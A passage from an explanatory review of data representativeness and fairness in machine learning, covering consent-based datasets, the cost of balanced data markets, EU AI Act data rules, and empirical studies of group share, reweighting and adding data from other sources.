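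Participants signed forms that explained how others would use their images and biometric data, and they described their own ancestry and pronouns. They can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony AI has promised to replace withdrawn images where it can, so that the dataset keeps its size and variety. To protect privacy, the team used an image generator to paint over bystanders, number plates and bank cards, then checked every image by hand. It also made some personal details less precise and released others only as totals.

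The team told its suppliers to pay everyone at least the local minimum wage, and checked the rates the suppliers reported against international figures. The median payment to people in the pictures was 12 times the applicable minimum wage. These comparisons depend on estimates of how long each task took.

Xiang and colleagues could still use a dataset of this size to find faults in existing models. They tested software for eight tasks, such as detecting and comparing faces, as well as general-purpose models that answer questions about images. They found lower performance for older people, which earlier work had not documented, and strong stereotypes linked to pronouns and ancestry.

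FHIBE, a consent-based image dataset that Sony AI built for testing models, does not show that consent can work at the scale of modern training. The original CLIP model trained on nearly 40,000 times as many images as FHIBE contains. Casual Conversations v2, an earlier consent-based video dataset, has 2.8 times as many people, but it shows mostly their heads and shoulders and has far less detailed labels. FHIBE's coverage is also uneven. About 45% of its images come from Africa, 4.4% from Europe and 0.3% from low-income economies, and nobody in it is under 18.

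Good terms for participants also do not control how others use the finished models. FHIBE's licence forbids attempts to identify the people in the dataset, but it cannot stop a company from using the data to improve a face-recognition product and then selling that product to a government the participants fear.

### Who pays for balance

Paying people properly raises the price of each example, and examples from small groups often already cost more. The allocation methods in earlier sections took a collector's budget as fixed. But in a market, sellers decide how much data to produce, so a rule about the mix of examples may change the total produced. *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (Chaintreau, Maio and Ziani, 2025) models this mathematically.

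Sellers in the model produce examples at a fixed cost, and buyers pay for accurate predictions about each group. A group's accuracy follows a learning curve that depends only on that group's own examples:

accuracy(n) = Z − a × n^(−b).

Z is the limit, and a and b set the shape of the curve. Left alone, sellers keep producing examples from a group until the last one brings in only as much as it costs. If they produce any at all, the number is

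n = (a × b × value / cost)^(1/(b+1)),

where "value" is the price that buyers pay for accuracy on that group multiplied by the number of buyers who pay it. If b = 1 and one group is worth a hundredth as much as another at the same cost per example, sellers will produce a tenth as many examples of it. No seller needs to be prejudiced for the data to be unbalanced.

The marketplace can respond by accepting only datasets with a required mix. The next table applies the model to three invented markets in which accuracy is 0.9 − 20/n. An example costs $1 for group A and $2 for group B. The values of A and B are $200 and $10 in the small market, $50,000 and $1,000 in the medium one, and $5 million and $1,000 in the large one.

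| Market | Rule | Examples, A | Examples, B | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Sellers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 63 | 0 | 58% | none | $54 |
| Small | Equal numbers | 0 | 0 | none | none | $0 |
| Medium | None | 1,000 | 100 | 88.0% | 70.0% | $43,500 |
| Medium | Equal numbers | 583 | 583 | 86.6% | 86.6% | $42,400 |
| Large | None | 10,000 | 100 | 89.8% | 70.0% | $4,480,500 |
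| Large | Equal numbers | 5,774 | 5,774 | 89.7% | 89.7% | $4,466,300 |

In the medium market, the rule raises accuracy for group B by almost 17 points. Sellers give up 2.5% of their profit, and buyers who serve group A get slightly less accurate predictions. In effect, money that buyers spend on predictions about A pays for most of B's new examples. In the large market, sellers lose only 0.3% of their profit. Chaintreau and colleagues proved that the share of profit lost shrinks towards zero as at least one group's value grows. The loss in dollars can still rise, as it does here, from about $1,100 to $14,200.

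Under the rule, the small market collapses. Sellers would lose money on any dataset they could offer, so they produce nothing. Group B gains nothing, and group A's buyers lose the predictions they had. Chaintreau and colleagues proved that every required mix would destroy some market. If sellers already produce examples of every group, a rule of equal numbers never drives them out, but any other fixed mix might. These proofs assume that all groups have the same learning curve.

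The model probably overstates the cost of balance, because it makes each seller match the required mix alone, whereas real sellers could specialise in different groups and balance one another. It also rules out learning about one group from another group's data. On the other hand, it includes only sellers, buyers and the marketplace, not the people whose faces or voices make up the data. Fair pay for them would appear only as a higher cost per example.

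For a small market, such as speech software for a language with few speakers, the result is an argument for subsidies over quotas. A charity or government that paid for the missing examples could improve the balance without making existing production unprofitable. Chaintreau and colleagues note that non-profit organisations already subsidise training data.

### What European law requires and permits

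The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, obliges some developers to look for gaps in their data, while data-protection law limits the information they may use to find them. Article 10 of the Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". The data must also suit the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and take account of the places and circumstances of its use. These requirements cover accuracy, fairness and at least part of robustness.

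Article 10 also addresses several of the critics' points. Developers must consider where their data came from and, for personal data, why they were first collected. They must state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent"; the health-cost algorithm failed on this point. They must also examine the data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially in systems whose outputs shape their own future data, as a lender's refusals do. They must then take suitable steps against those biases. They must also identify any data gaps that prevent them from complying and work out how to address them.

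To compare error rates by ethnicity, a developer needs to know people's ethnicity. EU data-protection law forbids using data on ethnicity and other "special categories" of personal data, such as health and political opinions, unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act contained an exception for bias checks, but only for providers of high-risk systems (broadly, the organisations that develop them).

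The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a broader exception in a new Article 4a. It extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems (deployers) and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The stated reason is that bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system, or in systems outside the high-risk category. Article 4a gives these newly included organisations permission but does not require them to check for bias.

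An organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only when this is strictly necessary, and it must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It has to limit reuse, replace names with codes or take similar precautions, control who sees the data, and record why it needed them. It may not pass the data to anyone else, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

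These conditions address some worries about surveillance but make long-term checks harder. A lender that deletes its applicants' ethnicity after correcting its model may have to ask for it again when circumstances change. The ban on sharing also prevents one organisation from using this exception to supply sensitive data to others. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data-protection authorities recommended that use of such data remain strictly necessary and clearly defined in scope.

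The Omnibus also postponed the duties in Article 10, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already fall under certain EU safety laws. The European Union blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The permission in Article 4a already applies, so developers may use sensitive data to look for bias more than a year before most of them are required to look for it.

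Many existing systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act's requirements apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Neither law specifies how many examples make a dataset "sufficiently representative". Yalta and Yalta complain that current rules set goals for training data but offer little practical help in choosing among sources. They propose treating kinds of data like investments. A regulator would cap the total risk, including unequal effects on groups, poor records of origin and instability when conditions change. A developer would then choose the mix of data that performs best under the cap. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh unfairness to one group against a loss of privacy for another.

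## How much a group's share of the data matters, and whether reweighting can replace it

European law does not specify how many examples make a dataset representative, and experiments have not found one number that fits every task. A group's error rate depends heavily on its share of the training data in some tasks, while in others removing the group altogether makes almost no difference. Reweighting can sometimes make up for a poor mix of groups, mostly when the mix is very poor.

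### Faces before and after an audit

The best-known evidence that a group's share of the data matters comes from tests of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist classified the members' skin types. The researchers ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in spring 2017. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions.

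| Company | Error, all faces, 2017 | Error, all faces, 2018 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

No company's error rate for lighter-skinned men exceeded 0.8% in either year. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces in 2017 but accounted for 61% to 72% of each product's errors. The pattern was the same among South African members, whose portraits were consistently good, so poor photographs were not the main reason.

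The second audit is good evidence that the companies could fix most of these errors. Microsoft's new version cut its error rate on darker-skinned women from 20.8% to 1.5%, so the portraits must have contained the information needed to classify them. The companies did not have the test portraits, so they could not have trained on them. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women in August 2018, so the whole industry had not improved at the same pace.

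The audits are weaker evidence about the effect of a group's share of the data. None of the companies had disclosed its training data, so outsiders could not tell how many darker-skinned women it contained. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 80% and 86% of two public face collections, but those collections were for testing software. In 2017 Face++ had its lowest error rate, 0.7%, on darker-skinned men, so skin type alone cannot explain its results. The companies also changed both their software and their training data between the audits, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change reduced errors.

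### Five datasets with the share under control

To isolate the effect of a group's share of the training data, Rolf and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and varied that share between 0 and 100 percent. They did this ten times for each of five datasets, with and without reweighting.

| Data | What the model predicts | Groups | Effect of reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures | Whether the subject moves by air or land | Animals, vehicles | Helped when one group was rare |
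| Skin lesions | Whether the lesion is malignant | Patients aged 55 and over, younger patients | Helped when one group was rare |
| Book reviews | Star rating | History, fantasy | Raised the loss |
| Online courses | Whether a student earns a certificate | Less educated, more educated | Little effect |
| Adult census | Whether income exceeds $50,000 | Women, men | Little effect |

In the dataset of small pictures, the overall loss rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. In the skin lesion dataset, it rose sharply when less than 20% of the pictures came from older patients. Between these extremes, the overall loss was nearly flat. In the other three datasets, the mix affected the overall result less.

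The losses of individual groups could still change considerably in that flat middle range. A collector can therefore often move a long way towards the mix that suits a badly served group without noticeably raising the average loss. A developer who watches only the average would see no reason to make that change.

Rolf and colleagues tried two kinds of reweighting on the pictures. Both helped most when a group was almost absent from the training set, and helped less as the mix of groups approached the best one. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss, helped the groups more than importance weighting did and sometimes lowered the overall loss too. They tried only importance weighting on the other three datasets, where it had little effect or, for book reviews, did harm.

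A calculation shows why weights are an imperfect substitute for examples. Suppose a lender has a share α_A of its training data from group A and α_B from group B, and uses weights so that each group counts for half of the average loss. If s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the loss within each group, the variance of that estimated average is

(1/n) × (0.25 × s_A² / α_A + 0.25 × s_B² / α_B).

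Suppose 900 examples from group A and 100 from group B are reweighted so that both groups count equally. If the losses vary equally in both groups, the estimated average loss has 2.8 times the variance it would have with 500 examples from each, so the 1,000 reweighted examples give the same precision as about 360 collected evenly. If the losses in group B have twice the standard deviation of those in group A, the best mix is one-third A and two-thirds B, and the reweighted examples give the same precision as only about 220 collected in that mix.

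Rolf and colleagues proved more generally that the best weight for each group is proportional to 1/s_g. With any other weights, a different mix of examples could estimate the same average more precisely. The result is about estimating a given model's loss, so it does not directly predict how accurate a newly trained model will be.

Recording each person's group and giving it to the model as an input can even hurt a very small group. When Rolf and colleagues did this, the losses of groups with few examples could rise more steeply, probably because the models had to learn about those groups from almost no data.

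### Estimating the best share from a pilot

If the best mix differs between tasks, a collector could try to estimate it from a small first sample. Rolf and colleagues tested this on the book reviews, starting with 2,500 reviews from each genre. They fitted their formula for each genre's loss, used it to choose the mix with the lowest predicted worst-group loss, and drew a new training set in that mix. On average, this gave a lower worst-group loss than sampling genres equally or by population share, without raising the overall loss.

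However, the recommended mixes were erratic. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 4% for a new training set of 5,000 reviews, and from almost nothing to 82% for one of 40,000. A pilot can give a rough direction for the next round of data collection, but it is a poor basis for planning a round eight times its size.

The formula also assumes that extra data from one group never hurts performance on another. Rolf and colleagues found an exception in the skin pictures, which came from several studies. The largest, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training pictures, and all of SONIC's showed benign lesions. Leaving out SONIC made the model better at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones in the other studies, raising the usual score for this from 0.890 to 0.905 out of 1.

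### Groups whose share barely matters

Alloula and colleagues ran a broader test of whether a group's share affects its accuracy. They divided each of four datasets in several ways, such as by patients' sex or scanner type. For every division, they made 11 training sets of equal size, in which one group supplied from 0% to 100% of the examples in steps of 10%. They continued training partly trained models on each set, repeated this nine times, and fitted a straight line to the results.

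The slope of the line is the change in a group's accuracy as its share of the data goes from 0 to 100%. On the three real-world datasets, the slope ranged from 0 to about 0.14, or 14 percentage points. The next table gives examples in points of balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases. Retraining only the last layer leaves most of the model unchanged.

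| Task | Groups | Slope, whole model retrained | Slope, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays | Front or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| | Women or men | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| | White or non-white patients | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Finding malignant skin lesions | Source of the pictures | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| | Women or men | 5.8 | 0.4 |
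| Finding toxic online comments | Mentions sexual orientation or not | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| | Mentions race or not | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| | Written before or after 2017 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

When Alloula and colleagues split the skin pictures and the comments at random and retrained the whole model, the slopes were −1.0 and 0.8 points. Slopes of about a point on those two datasets may be due to chance. The larger slopes are not, and they follow no simple rule about what kind of group matters. Patients' sex made almost no difference on chest X-rays but a difference of nearly six points on skin pictures.

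The amount of earlier training may explain part of that contrast. The X-ray models had trained on about 33,000 images from the same collection, covering all the groups, while the skin models had trained on only 2,000. A group's share of the new data should matter less if the model has already learned most of what it needs to make accurate predictions for that group.

Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for why some groups benefit from a larger share:

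- The group was rare in the earlier training data.
- The model was already doing badly on it.
- Positive and negative cases were very unequal in number.

None of these three explanations predicted the slopes on all three real-world datasets. For example, fewer than a quarter of the X-rays showed patients with medical support devices, yet retraining the last layer on more X-rays of such patients hardly helped them. On the skin pictures, all three explanations failed completely.

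The usual explanations still correlated with how much a group's share of the data mattered on some datasets. On the online comments, the correlation was very strong for both the model's earlier accuracy on the group and the imbalance between the group's positive and negative cases, with absolute values of 0.93 and 0.95. Earlier accuracy was also moderately correlated with it on chest X-rays, at 0.52. A developer might reasonably suspect that a group on which the model does poorly needs more data, but should check before paying for it.

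These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Rolf and colleagues, because both teams found that share matters most at the extremes. In Alloula and colleagues' experiments, the slopes between 0 and 10% and between 90 and 100% were on average about twice as steep as across the whole range. They also tried fitting Rolf and colleagues' formula, but the estimates were very uncertain for groups whose share barely mattered, since there was no trend to fit.

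### When a model represents the groups differently

Alloula and colleagues proposed their own explanation, the latent separation hypothesis. A neural network converts each picture or text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer uses them to make a prediction. If sick women and sick men have similar representations, and so do healthy women and healthy men, a last layer trained only on men should also work for women. If men's and women's representations differ, the last layer may need examples of both.

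They measured the difference with total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose that for both sick and healthy people, the distance between the two groups' representations is at most ε. If a developer trains two last layers on different mixes of the groups, then

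|difference in accuracy on a group| ≤ 2ε + |difference in overall accuracy|.

Each group's representations differ by at most ε from those of the whole population, so any last layer's balanced accuracy on the group is within ε of its balanced accuracy on everyone. When one last layer replaces another, the change in the group's balanced accuracy is therefore within 2ε of the overall change. For ordinary accuracy, this bound also requires the two groups to have the same proportion of sick people. If ε is 0.01 and overall accuracy changes by half a point, a group's accuracy can change by at most 2.5 points.

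The bound can show that a group's share will not matter much, but a large ε does not prove that it will. Alloula and colleagues illustrated this by training models to classify red and green pictures of handwritten digits as odd or even. Leaving digits under 5, or digits over 5, out of the training data sharply lowered accuracy on the missing digits, while the mix of colours hardly mattered. The distance was 0.17 between low and high digits and about half that between colours, so the bound allowed the colour mix to change accuracy by about 17 points. Random groups were almost as far apart as the colours, which suggests that much of the measured distance came from estimation error.

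Measured distances were still a useful guide in practice. When Alloula and colleagues retrained whole models or trained them from scratch, the correlation between distance and the effect of share ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. In one experiment they also penalised a model for representing groups differently. The distance fell by about 13% and the slope fell from 0.01 to zero, as the hypothesis predicts. But the slope was so small to begin with that this is only weak evidence of cause and effect.

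Alloula and colleagues' most practical test used two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. Both models' representations differed most between imaging views and between procedures, followed by age groups, ethnic groups and the sexes. The researchers therefore predicted that a hospital adapting either model should balance its images by view and procedure first. Doing so raised average accuracy on those groups by two to three points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

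A hospital could make this check before collecting thousands of new images, though it would need some labelled examples from every group. The results do not justify ignoring race, because Alloula and colleagues compared only white with non-white patients, and a small group within the non-white category might still need more data. They warn that others could misuse their work to avoid investing in data on marginalised people.

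### Balanced data and unequal errors

Training on equal numbers of examples from each group does not guarantee equal error rates. Alloula and colleagues cite medical studies by Nina Weng and colleagues on chest X-rays and by Kate Čevora and colleagues on scans of abdominal organs. In some cases, accuracy on images of women stayed the same or fell as the share of women in the training set rose. They also cite Estanislao Claucich and colleagues, who found that fairness was not always greatest when groups had equal shares of the data, and attributed this to the task being harder for some groups than others.

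Other researchers have had much better results with balancing. The title of a 2022 paper by Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues gives its main finding: *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Simple balancing means discarding examples from large groups or repeating examples from small ones until the groups are equal in size. Discarding can shrink a dataset drastically. In the bird photographs described earlier, the smallest of the four groups had 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, so equalizing the groups this way would leave only 224.

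Balancing can work even after discarding so much data, probably because it removes spurious correlations. In the bird photographs, each group is a combination of a bird and a background, so equalising the groups removes the misleading link between the two. Balancing women and men removes no such link if sex was not a misleading clue. Alloula and colleagues describe the differences between their groups as non-spurious, which may be why balancing helped less in their study.

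Repeating the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land adds no new birds or landscapes, and a model that memorises them may learn little that applies to other photographs.

### Newer ways to weight and correct

Recent methods choose a weight for each example instead of each group. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, Fair-BADS, for training data whose labels reflect prejudice. Fair-BADS gives more weight to examples that agree with a small trusted set. It also estimates a range of plausible models and weights for each group, and pulls these estimates towards a common centre so that a large group does not dominate.

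Zhang and colleagues tested it by corrupting the labels in three face-image datasets, at rates that depended on the person's group, and training models to predict gender. One of their three fairness measures was the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between groups in the share of actual positive cases that the model correctly identifies.

On one dataset with heavily corrupted labels, the best overall version of Fair-BADS raised accuracy from 82.1% to 85.9% and cut the gap from 19.2 points to 5.2. On another with milder corruption, the same version left accuracy almost unchanged and widened the gap from 8.8 points to 11.6. On that second dataset, an older method that adjusts how often each group appears in training did worse than ordinary training on both accuracy and the gap. Each figure averages only three runs.

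Fair-BADS addresses biased labels, which collecting more of the same data would not fix, but it requires first collecting trusted examples. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing those examples with predictions from an existing CLIP model. In the heavily corrupted case, this gave 84.7% accuracy and a gap of 9.5 points, which was better than ordinary training but worse than using trusted labels. The experiments do not test what happens when a group is missing from the data, which reweighting could not fix.

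Adjusting a model's decisions after training can be unreliable too. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether common fairness fixes still work when the data change slightly. They inferred possible causal relationships among the variables in a dataset, then used these to generate similar datasets that fitted the original about equally well. Of two well-known methods for adjusting decisions, one had a consistent effect on fairness in 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and model, and the other in 2 of 15. The generated data came from simplified models of cause and effect, so the methods might do better or worse when real data change.

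### More information instead of more people

A collector can also record more about each person. Zhang and Harman (2021), in *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness*, found that adding features, the pieces of information a model uses, improved fairness by 38% on average. According to Monjezi and colleagues, Zhang and Harman also found that more samples did not improve fairness.

This fits Chen and colleagues' analysis, since variance may already be low with a large dataset, while new features can still reduce noise. But a dataset can grow without increasing one group's share, so the finding does not show that targeted collection fails.

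The advice to add features does not always hold either. In one dataset that Monjezi and colleagues generated from the Adult census data, removing features such as working hours and marital status widened the equal-opportunity gap between women and men by up to 15 points. In a closely related dataset, removing features narrowed the gap in every case they tried, by up to 13 points. The two datasets differed in whether sex influenced occupation or the other way round, and the original data were not enough to determine which was right.

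### An experiment for a particular task

Results from one task carry over so poorly to another that a developer considering a large data purchase should run a small trial first. Suppose the lender in the running example, with 900 records from group A and 100 from group B, can afford a few hundred more. It could train and compare five models.

| Model | Training records |
|---|---|
| Original | The existing 1,000 |
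| Reweighted | The existing 1,000, with those from B counting for more |
| Same mix | The existing 1,000, plus 270 from A and 30 from B |
| Targeted | The existing 1,000, plus 300 from B |
| More detailed | The existing 1,000, with one more fact about each person |

The same-mix and targeted models are trained on the same number of records, so any consistent difference between them comes from B's share of the data. Under the learning curve assumed earlier, B's error would fall from 24% to 21.5% with the same mix and to 14% with targeted records. If reweighting alone brought it close to 14%, the lender could save its money. If B's error stayed near 24% in all of the first four models but fell in the more detailed one, the lender should spend its budget on better records.

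The lender should train each model many times on resampled data and compare the averages. It also needs enough people from group B to test the models on. With 500 of them, an estimated error rate of 14% would typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points, and with 2,000 by about 0.8. Even 500 is more than the 300 new training records, so for a scarce group the test data may cost more than the training data. A clear result would also apply only to purchases of about that size, since the next 3,000 records from B may not help a great deal even if the first 300 do.

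## Whether more data from more sources helps

Records from a scarce group may be expensive or impossible to buy, while large amounts of other data are often easy to get. A hospital can borrow records from other hospitals, and a developer of image software can download billions of pictures from the web. The extra data fills some of the gaps, but a new source also changes the mix of cases a model learns from, and more data from a skewed source has the same skew.

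### Why a huge sample can be worth so little

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how far the average of any dataset lies from the average of the whole population. The error is exactly

ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ,

where f is the share of the population in the dataset and σ is the standard deviation of whatever it measures. The last term, ρ, is the correlation between a person's value and whether the dataset includes that person. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero. Nothing does so when people decide for themselves whether to answer, or when an institution records only those who come to it.

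Matching this error to the typical error of a random sample gives the number of random draws that would be equally accurate:

n_eff ≈ (f / (1 − f)) / ρ².

Meng used a survey from before the 2016 US presidential election to estimate that ρ was about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. If 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, had answered such a survey, their answers would be about as informative as 400 random draws, since the formula gives (0.01 / 0.99) / 0.000025 ≈ 400.

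A tiny difference in response rates is enough to produce that correlation. If half of all voters support a candidate, it arises when 0.95% of supporters and 1.05% of other voters answer the survey. The survey then puts support at 47.5%. An analyst who treated the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points, when the true error is 2.5 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes us more certain of a wrong answer.

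The formula does not include the number of people in the sample, so a 1% sample of a population ten times as large would contain 23 million people and still be worth about 400 random draws. Covering a larger share of the population helps, but the sample has to include nearly everyone. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that a 99% sample has almost no error even if it is somewhat biased, and that this misleads people into trusting samples just because they are big. With ρ at 0.005, a dataset covering 80% of American voters would be worth 160,000 random draws, far fewer than the 11.6 million in a 5% random sample.

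Meng's formula is about estimating an average, and it applies to trained models only by analogy. A model might still learn the right link between income and repayment from a lender's dataset that includes too many rich people, as long as the dataset is equally likely to include repayers and defaulters with the same income. If defaulters are missing at every income level, the model's predictions of repayment will be too high, and adding more records of the same kind will not lower them.

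### Borrowing records from other hospitals

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, tested what happens when a hospital adds other hospitals' records to its own. They used 12 of the largest hospitals in eICU, a collection of intensive-care records from 208 American hospitals. Each hospital supplied the records of 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing. The task was to predict which patients would die, and the main score was the chance that a model would rate a patient who died as riskier than one who survived.

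Adding records from hospital 443 raised this score by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420. Records from another hospital make the training set larger, which reduces variance, but they also make it less similar to the hospital's own patients. The share of patients who were Black ranged from 1% to 53% across the hospitals, and one hospital had a death rate of 1.9%, compared with 5 to 10% at the others.

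Shen and colleagues picked suitable partners by training a simple model to tell two hospitals' records apart, reasoning that similar hospitals would be hard to distinguish. The resulting score had a correlation of −0.30 with how well a model trained at one hospital worked at the other, so it explained only about 9% of the variation. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not significantly predict performance. The score was still useful at hospital 199, where training on the hospital's own records gave 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, and a mixture of all the hospitals left it at 0.842.

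The effects on groups were much less consistent. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy at hospital 443 from 58.3% to 83.3%, but the same strategy lowered it at hospital 199 from 75% to 50%. Shen and colleagues suspected that small samples were the cause. Hospital 199 had only 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a test set of 400 would include about seven.

### What the added records did for each group

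Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied the groups directly in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*. For each of the 12 hospitals, they trained models on 1,000 of its patients, then added 1,000 patients from another hospital or, as a control, 1,000 more from the same one. They also used MIMIC-IV, which contains records from one Boston hospital, and treated its emergency, elective and urgent admissions as three separate sources.

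Overall gains often came with losses for particular groups. At hospital 458, adding any source improved accuracy overall and for both Black and White patients, but it nearly always reduced accuracy for patients whose recorded race was "Other". At hospital 420, accuracy rose overall and for White patients but sometimes fell sharply for Black and "Other" patients, even when the added records came from the same hospital. At hospital 167, every addition made the model better at ranking patients by risk overall but worse at ranking Black patients. In Boston, adding emergency admissions to the training data for the urgent-admissions model cut accuracy for one minority group by 4.2 percentage points but barely changed overall accuracy.

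Some of this volatility is probably chance. A test set of 400 patients from hospital 458 would include about 21 in the "Other" group, so a single patient could change that group's accuracy by nearly five percentage points.

Tan and colleagues then checked three sensible rules for choosing a source to help a group:

- Take the source in which the group has the largest share.
- Take the one with the most patients from the group.
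- Take the one whose patients from the group are most similar to the hospital's own.

None of the three rules reliably predicted whether a group's accuracy would rise with logistic regression or a model built from decision trees. With a neural network designed for sequences, all three predicted gains for Black patients, but not consistently for other groups. The Boston data add little evidence, because each correlation is based on nine combinations of admissions and the paper's tables list the same accuracy changes under different group names.

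These results qualify the case for collecting data by group. Rolf and colleagues' allocation formula, like distribution tailoring, treats a group's records as equally useful wherever they come from, but Black patients at one hospital, for example, may differ from those at another.

Outcome rates were a better guide to whether adding data would raise accuracy. Tan and colleagues measured the mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of a group that a model predicts will die and the share that does die. If a model predicts death for 2% of a group in which 8% die, it is wrong about at least 6% of the group, so its accuracy cannot exceed 94%. Across all the minority groups, adding data that reduced the discrepancy tended to raise accuracy.

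This is of limited use to a collector. Calculating the discrepancy requires obtaining the new records, retraining the model and testing it on patients whose outcomes are known, and by then the collector could measure accuracy directly. Discrepancy and accuracy are also bound to move together to some extent, since the discrepancy consists of errors. Comparing hospitals' recorded death rates in advance would take less work, but in the 2024 study this did not predict how well models ranked patients.

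The researchers also tried calibration, a post-processing step that adjusts a model's predicted probabilities to match how often the outcome occurs. The next table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the best, middling and worst choices of added source.

| Added source | Black | Black, calibrated | Other | Other, calibrated | White | White, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
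| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues concluded that combining a well-chosen source with calibration works best, and calibration did raise the best case, averaged over the three groups, from 4.2 to 5.0 points. But Black patients' best result came without calibration, and after a bad choice of source, calibration made results worse for both Black and "Other" patients. Only White patients gained in every row. The choice of source mattered more than calibration, and the study did not find a dependable way to choose one in advance.

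### A hundred billion pictures

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested the effect of using far more data. They gathered 100 billion pairs of pictures and text from the web, removing harmful images and personal information but not filtering for quality or language. They then trained models similar to CLIP on the full set and on random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs. Each model trained on 100 billion examples in total, with pairs repeated when the set was smaller, so differences between the models came from the variety of the data rather than the amount of computing. The table gives error rates for the largest model.

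| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in ImageNet pictures | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Matching pictures to captions (COCO) | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Naming household objects from many countries | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Recognising landmarks around the world | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| Guessing where a household picture comes from | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

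Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion examples made no significant difference on the established tests, which mostly reflect Western life, but it did on the tests of cultural diversity. The largest gain was in guessing where a picture comes from, which is evidence that the model had learned more about how homes differ around the world. The benefit to users in those homes may be smaller, because errors in naming household objects fell by only 1.2 points.

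Less common languages also gained more than common ones, and the difference widened in larger models. Telugu made up 0.036% of the data, which is 3.6 million pairs in a collection of 10 billion and 36 million in one of 100 billion. The larger collection therefore gave models much more Telugu to learn from, while English, at 35%, already had billions of pairs in the smaller one.

However, collecting more of everything is a wasteful way to get more of something rare. Maori made up 0.001% of the data, or about a million pairs out of 100 billion. Another tenfold increase would add nine million Maori pairs and 900 billion others. For a language that rare, paying speakers to write or record material would probably be a better use of the money.

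Wang and colleagues tried to improve performance in less common languages without collecting more data. Seven of these languages together made up 0.8% of the collection, and the researchers raised each of them to 1% by showing its examples more often. For Maori, this meant using each pair about a thousand times as often as before. Performance in the seven languages improved markedly, while performance in common languages fell slightly. The average over all 36 tested languages rose.

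Quality filters had the opposite effect. Developers often use an existing CLIP model to discard pairs whose text and picture seem mismatched. Wang and colleagues compared the best 5 billion English pairs by this measure with 5 billion English pairs chosen at random. The filtered set gave better results on the Western tests but worse ones on cultural diversity and fairness. A second filter, which the team trained on its own multilingual data, had the same drawback. Presumably these filters, like those against poisoning, are more likely to reject unfamiliar material as a mistake.

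### Stereotypes in growing datasets

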